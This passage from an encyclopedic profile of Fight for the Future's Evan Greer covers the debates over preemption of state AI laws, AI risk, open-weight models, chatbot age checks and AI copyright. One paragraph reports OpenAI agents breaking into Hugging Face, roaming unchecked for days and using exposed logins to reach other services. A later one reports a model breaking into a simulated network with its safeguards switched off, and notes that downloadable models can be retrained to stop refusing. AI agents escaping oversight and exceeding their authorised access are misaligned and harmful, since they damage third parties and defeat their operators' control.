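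So Alex was right to say "could". The danger was greatest for limits on businesses, such as Portland's ban on private use, and smaller for the police bans the group first campaigned for. Under the Senate version, a state could also have kept all its laws by refusing the money. The five-year compromise would have been a particular problem for bans, since a ban is about the heaviest burden a law can place on a technology.

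### The arguments for and against preemption

Frazier and Thierer argue mainly that conflicting state rules are costly to follow. Legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states, and a company that operates nationally would have to follow every one that became law. Google can afford the lawyers more easily than a startup can. Two bills then pending in New York and Illinois would each have required AI developers to file a different kind of report and undergo regular outside audits. Some Democrats share the concern. Thierer writes in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads* that Governor Jared Polis of Colorado asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, including his own state's.

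Frazier and Thierer also rely on Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce. Congress has used that power to stop states from regulating airline fares and routes and from imposing discriminatory taxes on internet commerce. The White House adds that American companies cannot win the competition with China under "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", as SiliconANGLE's *Trump pushes back against states regulating AI with executive order* (2025) reported.

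Opponents answer that most bills never become law. In Common Dreams' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), they said that states had passed very few regulatory bills and had deliberately harmonised them, so the patchwork "has not materialized". The laws passed are a better measure of the patchwork than the number of bills introduced, but they show only the present situation. The 50 state legislatures are not obliged to keep coordinating, and Colorado's lawmakers postponed their law partly because of its cost and confusing provisions.

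The deeper disagreement is about whether general laws are enough. Frazier and Thierer point out that civil-rights, consumer-protection and product-liability law apply to a company whether or not it uses AI. The coalition replied in its letters that such laws are hard to enforce when nobody can see how a system works. A rejected tenant cannot easily sue for discrimination if she never learns that software scored her application, and the moratorium would have suspended state disclosure rules. This is a good answer, and it doesn't depend on the letters' claim that the moratorium amounted to "total immunity". That claim was untrue of the House version, under which companies would still have faced criminal provisions and probably general laws.

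The precedents do not settle the matter either. Federal regulators still oversee airline safety, but Congress blocked internet taxes without putting a new regime in their place, as Frazier and Thierer acknowledge. They think this light treatment served the internet well, while Greer's group sees a period in which companies built businesses on collecting people's data.

The argument that state AI laws would hurt the United States in its competition with China applies to only some of the laws the 2025 moratorium would have covered. An audit requirement might slow a company that is building the most capable models, but rules on how landlords screen tenants or whether shops may scan customers' faces would barely affect that competition.

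### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025, supporters of preemption tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025) contains the coalition's letter of 19 November, which more than 200 organisations signed, including Fight for the Future. The signatories called the plan "yet another egregious attempt" to slip preemption into unrelated legislation. Congress again left preemption out of the bill.

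Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December after a draft leaked on 20 November, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Because a president cannot repeal state laws, the order directed the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directed agencies to identify burdensome laws and withhold funds, including broadband money, from states that kept them. Shatorah Roberson of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law told PBS, in *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*, that the president had no authority to preempt state laws this way. Opponents challenged the order in court, and the cases were still going on in June 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium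 Policy*.

By then the agencies had done little of what the order required. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, complained that the Commerce Department had published neither its list of "onerous" state laws nor the notice that would make states with such laws ineligible for broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission was waiting for that list before considering a national disclosure standard. The Federal Trade Commission had not issued its statement on when federal consumer law overrides state AI rules.

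The administration's policy also spared the laws that matter most to Greer's original campaign. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national AI standard. It said the standard should not preempt rules on a state's "own use of AI", including by law enforcement, but made no such exception for laws on businesses. According to the Policing Project's *Unpacking the New Federal AI Policy*, states can still regulate police use of AI, including licence plate readers.

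Greer does not appear to have commented on the order. The group's nearest statement came a week earlier, on 4 December 2025, when its senior policy counsel, Matt Lane, wrote that preemption "lowers the ceiling for privacy and protections, rather than raising the floor" (Fight for the Future, 2025). A federal floor would set minimum protections that states could add to, whereas a ceiling would stop states from going further.

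### The three-year proposals of 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a narrower draft. It would have required companies to report incidents to federal regulators or face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In return, Congress would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, including California, New York and Illinois laws on the safety of the most capable models. States could still have regulated how people deploy and use AI, and enforced their privacy and civil-rights laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

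Most of Alex's objections from the year before would not apply to this draft. States could have kept their laws on facial recognition, tenant screening and hiring software, because those laws concern the use of AI. They would also have received some federal rules in exchange for the laws they lost. Lane's objection would still apply, because he had opposed preemption of state AI regulation in general.

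That same month, the White House and Blackburn began work on a different deal. Congress would block state AI regulation for three years and, in exchange, pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the NO FAKES Act against unauthorised digital copies of people, and age-verification requirements (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). Blackburn's support was new and would be key to passing it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Her office promised that the deal would contain no "blanket preemption" of AI or child-safety laws (IAPP, *A view from DC*).

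This was a poor offer to Greer, who also opposes the children's bills. She and the journalist Janus Rose wrote an op-ed about Democrats' support for such legislation. The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills* recommends the op-ed to readers who want to know why KOSA and age checks would hurt LGBTQ people. The Senate's KOSA would give online platforms a "duty of care" towards minors. Greer's group fears that the Federal Trade Commission under Trump would use this duty to censor material that LGBTQ teenagers rely on, and that age checks would make everyone show identification to use the internet.

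Removing preemption would not have been enough to win the group's support. The Senate's KOSA let states enforce strong protections, and 44 attorneys general preferred it to the House's KIDS Act for that reason, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison and bipartisan coalition oppose KIDS Act* (2026). When a Senate committee approved KOSA in August 2026, Fight for the Future campaign director Sarah Philips still called it one of the "bad internet bills". The House version had earlier seemed more promising to the group. In December 2025, Lane welcomed some of its changes but objected to its preemption of state law. The House passed the KIDS Act on 29 June 2026 without the duty of care, and Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal, who wrote KOSA, objected in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026).

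Some of the group's allies would find such a trade more tempting. The Tech Oversight Project, which signed the coalition letters from June 2025 on, supports the Senate's KOSA. In December 2025, it attacked House Republicans for pairing a "toothless" version with a ban on state AI laws (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). A package with a strong KOSA and narrow preemption could divide the coalition, which the 2025 moratorium never did. Lane had already said that bills like KOSA "unnecessarily divided" critics of big technology companies, while preemption brought them together.

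As of December 2026, Congress has passed none of the proposals to preempt state AI laws. The three leading federal bills on the most capable AI models, one of them from Trahan, would all leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None has become law. A Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still debating preemption on 2 December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). On state law, the three bills come close to Greer's 2019 call for federal privacy rules that left California's alone.

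## Views on AI regulation, AI danger and generative AI

On 14 September 2026, Greer made her clearest statement on what AI law should do. That week, the heads of major companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models had called for a pause in AI development. Her response, Fight for the Future's *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), is under 200 words and names no bill, so it shows more about her priorities than about how a law would work.

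### The September 2026 statement

Greer said "we can't trust the AI industry to regulate itself" or "really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", but she wanted people to believe them when they said their technology was dangerous. This is an awkward combination. A company that oversells its product's benefits may also oversell its power, and an alarming product can impress investors, so the case for believing in the danger has to rest on something besides the companies' word.

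In July, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office, describes the agents roaming the internet unchecked for four days and using exposed logins to reach at least four publicly available services. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

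Greer did not mention the incident, but it is probably the sort of thing she meant by "AI agent swarms", one of the two dangers she named. The other was humans using AI "to kill each other". These dangers call for different rules, because a government can limit what its armed forces do with AI, but preventing harm that nobody ordered is mostly up to the companies that build and run the agents. Greer called unregulated AI an existential threat to "human rights and liberty, if not humanity itself", which leaves it unclear how likely she thinks extinction is.

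She asked for "strict regulation" that would hold companies accountable for the harm they had already done and prevent more. Courts can already hold companies accountable for some past harm under existing law. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The threat of such suits encourages companies to be careful, but only up to the amount they can afford to pay. What Clearview could afford had already limited its class-action settlement, and a highly destructive cyberattack could cost far more. Preventing one would require rules that apply before anyone uses a model, such as mandatory tests or inspections. Greer did not say which rules she wanted or whether she supported the pause.

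Greer said Congress should listen to "independent experts, researchers, civil society, and the communities most impacted". She called the idea that industry leaders were best placed to write AI policy "horseshit". In August, when AI companies asked for government help against AI-enabled cyberattacks, JB Branch of Public Citizen had said they could not "fight tooth and nail against meaningful regulation" and then "cry for help". Greer's advice is easier to follow on policing or hiring software than on the most capable models, because people harmed by such software can describe what happened to them, while much of the knowledge of how those models misbehave is inside the companies.

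### From present harms to extreme risks

In 2023 hundreds of industry leaders signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war and pandemics, and many critics thought it was a distraction. An essay in Scientific American argued that the "real threat" was harm already happening, such as discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. That October, a coalition asked Congress, in a letter published by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2023), to consider how AI was already affecting "historically marginalized communities".

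Greer's group had similar priorities. In Fight for the Future (2023), her colleague Caitlin Seeley George said President Biden's executive order on AI had a "gaping hole" where limits on law enforcement should have been. She said AI should never make decisions about hiring and firing, identifying suspects, sentencing and parole, or military actions.

Greer took the same position on 15 May 2024, when Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, released a roadmap for AI legislation. In Fight for the Future's *Schumer’s new AI framework reads like it was written by Sam Altman* (2024), she said the roadmap contained almost nothing meaningful on "policing, immigration, and worker's rights", which she considered among the most urgent issues. She also objected to public money for military AI and complained that Clearview, Microsoft and Amazon had been given more of a hearing than human-rights groups.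 She did not mention extinction or AI systems acting on their own.

Her 2026 warning about agent swarms and "humanity itself" was therefore new, but her demands hardly changed. In both years she wanted rules that dealt with concrete harms, less influence for the companies, and protection for open source. She had not dismissed extreme risks in 2024, so raising them did not contradict her earlier position, and the summer of 2026 had given her good reason to do so. She also distrusted opposite messages from the industry, accusing lawmakers in 2024 of uncritically accepting its talk of innovation and warning them in 2026 against taking orders from executives who talked about danger.

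### Models anyone can download

Greer also asked lawmakers to avoid "undermining open source models or entrenching the largest players". This is the hardest of her conditions to reconcile with strict regulation. Most frontier AI companies run their best models on their own servers, where they can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw a faulty model. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which Greer's statements call an open source model. Users can retrain their copies to stop refusing dangerous requests, and nobody can recall them. A kill switch of the kind Representative Ted Lieu called for in August would not work on these copies. A strict rule therefore has to take effect before a model is released, and in the worst case it has to forbid the release.

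People who write open source software disagree about which of California's AI rules threaten it. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Mozilla (2024) warned of "serious harms" to the "open-source ecosystem", and the governor vetoed the bill. California's AI Transparency Act requires companies that license out AI image, video and audio generators to make sure licensees keep the hidden labels that mark the output as artificial. Open source licences normally let people change anything, so GitHub joined a coalition asking for amendments. Software Freedom Conservancy (2026) responded with a template letter for free-software supporters, disputing the companies' claim that the law conflicts with the principles of open source licences.

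The main argument for leaving open-weight models alone is about power: if only a few companies and governments can use the most capable AI, everyone else depends on their prices, terms and good behaviour. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* makes this case and recommends strengthening computer systems against attack instead of continually tightening access. The engineer Eric Rescorla adds a security argument in a working draft signed ekr (2026), pointing out that people who use a hosted model must send their data to its provider and trust the answers they get back. He considers open-weight models from trusted developers critical to reducing the risk of malicious ones, although he also describes AI models as powerful tools for attackers.

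Some of the support for open-weight AI is commercial. Microsoft (2026) published a letter in which dozens of companies said that open-weight AI would "strengthen competition" and "mitigate risk". Many of the signatories would presumably prefer to download a model rather than pay a competitor for one.

Zvi Mowshowitz took the opposing view in *AI #179 Part 2*, an August 2026 post on his blog, thezvi. He argued that a bill cannot deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks if it lets anyone publish any model they like, regardless of what the government decides about the model. He added that critics kept accusing a bill of killing open source even when it put no restrictions on open models and expensive ones on closed companies.

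Open-weight models are now good enough for this to matter. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best one was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders and the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, but safeguards would give little protection in a model that users can retrain. If the gap Epoch AI estimated holds, people will be able to download a comparable model around the middle of 2027.

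The evidence from real attacks is less alarming. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models. It also said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The Hugging Face break-in, the most serious incident of the summer, involved a frontier company's own agents.

Matt Lane, rather than Greer, gave the group's fullest answer. Mark Zuckerberg defended open source AI in an essay published on 10 August 2026, and Lane grudgingly agreed with him on that point. In a statement published by Fight for the Future, Lane said people needed capable open models "as much to defend ourselves as benefit ourselves". He said they would have to understand and counter AI attacks on voting systems and benefits infrastructure, and recognise when AI was manipulating or profiling them. Lane did not trust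 Zuckerberg's motives, and expected Meta to win the market with free models and then add parts that it controlled, as he thought Google had done with Android phones.

Lane's argument works well for scrutiny, since outsiders can examine an open-weight model much more closely than one they can only query. It is weaker on defence, because being able to download the model also helps attackers, who need to find only one vulnerability, while a county election office has to fix them all with a small staff.

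The conflict largely disappears for the harms Greer has campaigned on longest. A law that bars parole boards from letting AI make their decisions applies whichever model a board uses, so it need not restrict open source. But someone who downloads a model to attack a hospital will ignore rules on use, so a law to prevent that has to apply to the developer. Congress could require safety tests only for the most capable models, open or closed, before their release. Nearly all open source developers would be unaffected, but a model that failed might never be released. Neither Greer nor Lane appears to have said whether they would accept that.

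### Chatbots and age checks

Concern for free speech also limits which regulations Greer's group will support, as its opposition to the Kids Online Safety Act showed. On AI, the main example is the GUARD Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would bar under-18s from using "AI companions", chatbots that simulate a friend or partner, and require companies to check users' ages. Hawley had held a hearing at which bereaved parents told their stories, and the child-safety group Fairplay welcomed the bill in its *Statement on the GUARD Act* (2025).

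Jibran Ludwig, a policy strategist at Greer's group, called the bill "a Trojan horse for universal online ID checks" in April 2026, the day before a Senate committee considered it. Fight for the Future argued that the wording covered anyone who made a chatbot available, including social media platforms and companies with customer-service bots, and that adults would have to provide government ID or a biometric scan to use these chatbots. People will ask fewer sensitive questions if they know that a website can link the questions to their name. The group conceded in a footnote that the bill seemed meant to exclude customer-service bots but said the text did not do so.

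The senators then narrowed the bill to AI companions. EFF acknowledged that this dealt with some of the broadest concerns but still objected to age checks tied to people's real identities and to the hurdles for parents who want their teenagers to use a companion. The bill moved forward in the Senate, and Representatives Blake Moore, a Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, introduced a House version the same day, according to IAPP.

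Ludwig wanted "strong privacy protections for everyone" instead. These would limit what an AI companion company could do with the private things a teenager tells its chatbot, but they would not stop the chatbot from encouraging the teenager to self-harm. Greer's demand that companies be held responsible for the harm they cause addresses that problem better. Parents could sue over a dangerous product without anyone having to show ID, but only after a child had been hurt.

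### Copyright in what AI produces

Blake Reid opened a conference, recorded in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026), by separating two questions about generative AI, which produces text, images, music and video. The first is whether companies may train models on copyrighted work without permission, and the second is whether anyone can own the copyright in what a model produces. Greer's group has campaigned mostly on the second. Greer is a musician, but the group's statements on the subject come from her colleague Lia Holland.

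In September 2023 Fight for the Future and United Musicians and Allied Workers asked Congress to stop large corporations from getting copyright in works with "significant AI-enabled elements". Four other organisations, including the Freelancers Union, joined them for a day of action on 2 October, according to The Art Newspaper (2023). The demand was a response to "work for hire", under which the company that pays for a work owns the copyright and the artist keeps no rights. Fight for the Future argued that companies would have a strong incentive to stop paying artists if they could own AI-made work on the same terms. Holland said that if corporations want copyrights, "they've got to at least pay human beings to make their content".

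The US Copyright Office already refused to register works made entirely by AI. In PetaPixel's *Day of Action Urges Congress to Ban Companies Copyrighting AI Works* (2023), Holland said that companies were trying to get around this. Fight for the Future's *Music and human rights leaders to hold Monday AI Day Of Action* (2023) gave the example of film studios, which had proposed letting AI draft scripts and having people edit them so that the studios could claim copyright. The Writers Guild had just won protection against this by striking, but most artists have no union.

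The proposal would work best against companies that depend on exclusive rights. A studio would hesitate to make a film that anyone could legally copy, but a firm that needs a pattern for its packaging might not care. The pattern designer Tanya Heidrich told Hyperallergic, in *Artists Call on Congress to Stop Corporations From Copyrighting AI Art*, that she could imagine such customers licensing AI designs instead of hers. Without copyright, the AI company would have little to license, but its customers could still choose a cheap pattern that nobody owns over an expensive one by Heidrich. The word "significant" would also be hard to apply, since many films and recordings now use some AI.

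Congress has not passed such a law. A federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025 that a copyrighted work needs a human author, and the Copyright Office had said in January that writing a prompt is not normally enough to meet that requirement. People can still own what they add to AI material, and a company that employs them can own it as work for hire. Under their plan, the studios would therefore still have rights in whatever their human editors contributed.

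The campaign tried to help artists by reducing what corporations can own, without creating new rights. This approach fits the group, which still ends its web pages with "No copyright intended!" and became known for fighting two copyright bills.

### Training, licensing and digital replicas

Many artists want stronger copyright. The illustrator Karla Ortiz, whose paintings were used to train image generators without permission, told the Senate in 2023 that generative AI would "make an already difficult living impossible". Creators launched the "Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign in January 2026 to get AI companies to license the work they train on. The group's 2023 proposal would not help Ortiz on this point, because it concerns only who owns the output.

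American law has not settled whether companies need such licences. The companies rely on fair use, which allows some copying without permission, depending largely on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. Two California judges accepted that defence in June 2025, though one said such copying would often be illegal, according to The Rio Times. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the fair use defence of ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. Lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

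Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which received final approval in July 2026, did not resolve the question either, because it concerned books the company had downloaded from pirate websites. It came to about $3,000 for each of an estimated 500,000 books, according to IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech’s Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026).

Compulsory licensing would conflict with Greer's wish not to entrench the largest companies, since a small open source developer could not afford the $1.5 billion that Anthropic could. Much of the money might also go to the corporations that own large catalogues. For example, D.C. Bar's *The Sound of AI* reports that Universal Music settled its case against the AI music company Udio in October 2025, the same month that a group of artists sued Udio's developer and its competitor Suno. These are good reasons to doubt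 that licensing would rescue most working artists, but they do not answer Ortiz's complaint about consent.

The group's sharpest disagreement with performers is over the NO FAKES Act, which would give everyone a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness. More than 16,000 performers have asked Congress to pass it, according to No Film School's *16,000+ Actors Sign SAG-AFTRA Letter Demanding Congress Pass the NO FAKES Act*. In an email to supporters from "Lia at Fight for the Future", the group called an earlier version a "Little Mermaid" bill, after the character who signs away her voice. It warned that media companies would write contracts requiring artists to hand over their likenesses, and that anyone could get a video removed by claiming it was a deepfake.

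The email overstated the danger of the contracts. The 2024 House bill it linked to did not let living people sell the right outright, and it generally limited an adult's licence to ten years. Still, ten years can be most of a pop singer's career, and a newcomer has little power to refuse a label's terms.

The objection about removals is stronger, and the group shares it with major civil-liberties organisations. In a July 2025 letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), the group, the American Civil Liberties Union and others said the bill would "struggle to survive constitutional review" and asked for narrower remedies. The sponsors introduced a revised version in May 2026, and the group and its allies wrote to oppose it too. EFF, another signatory, called it a "sweeping new intellectual property right that threatens free expression".
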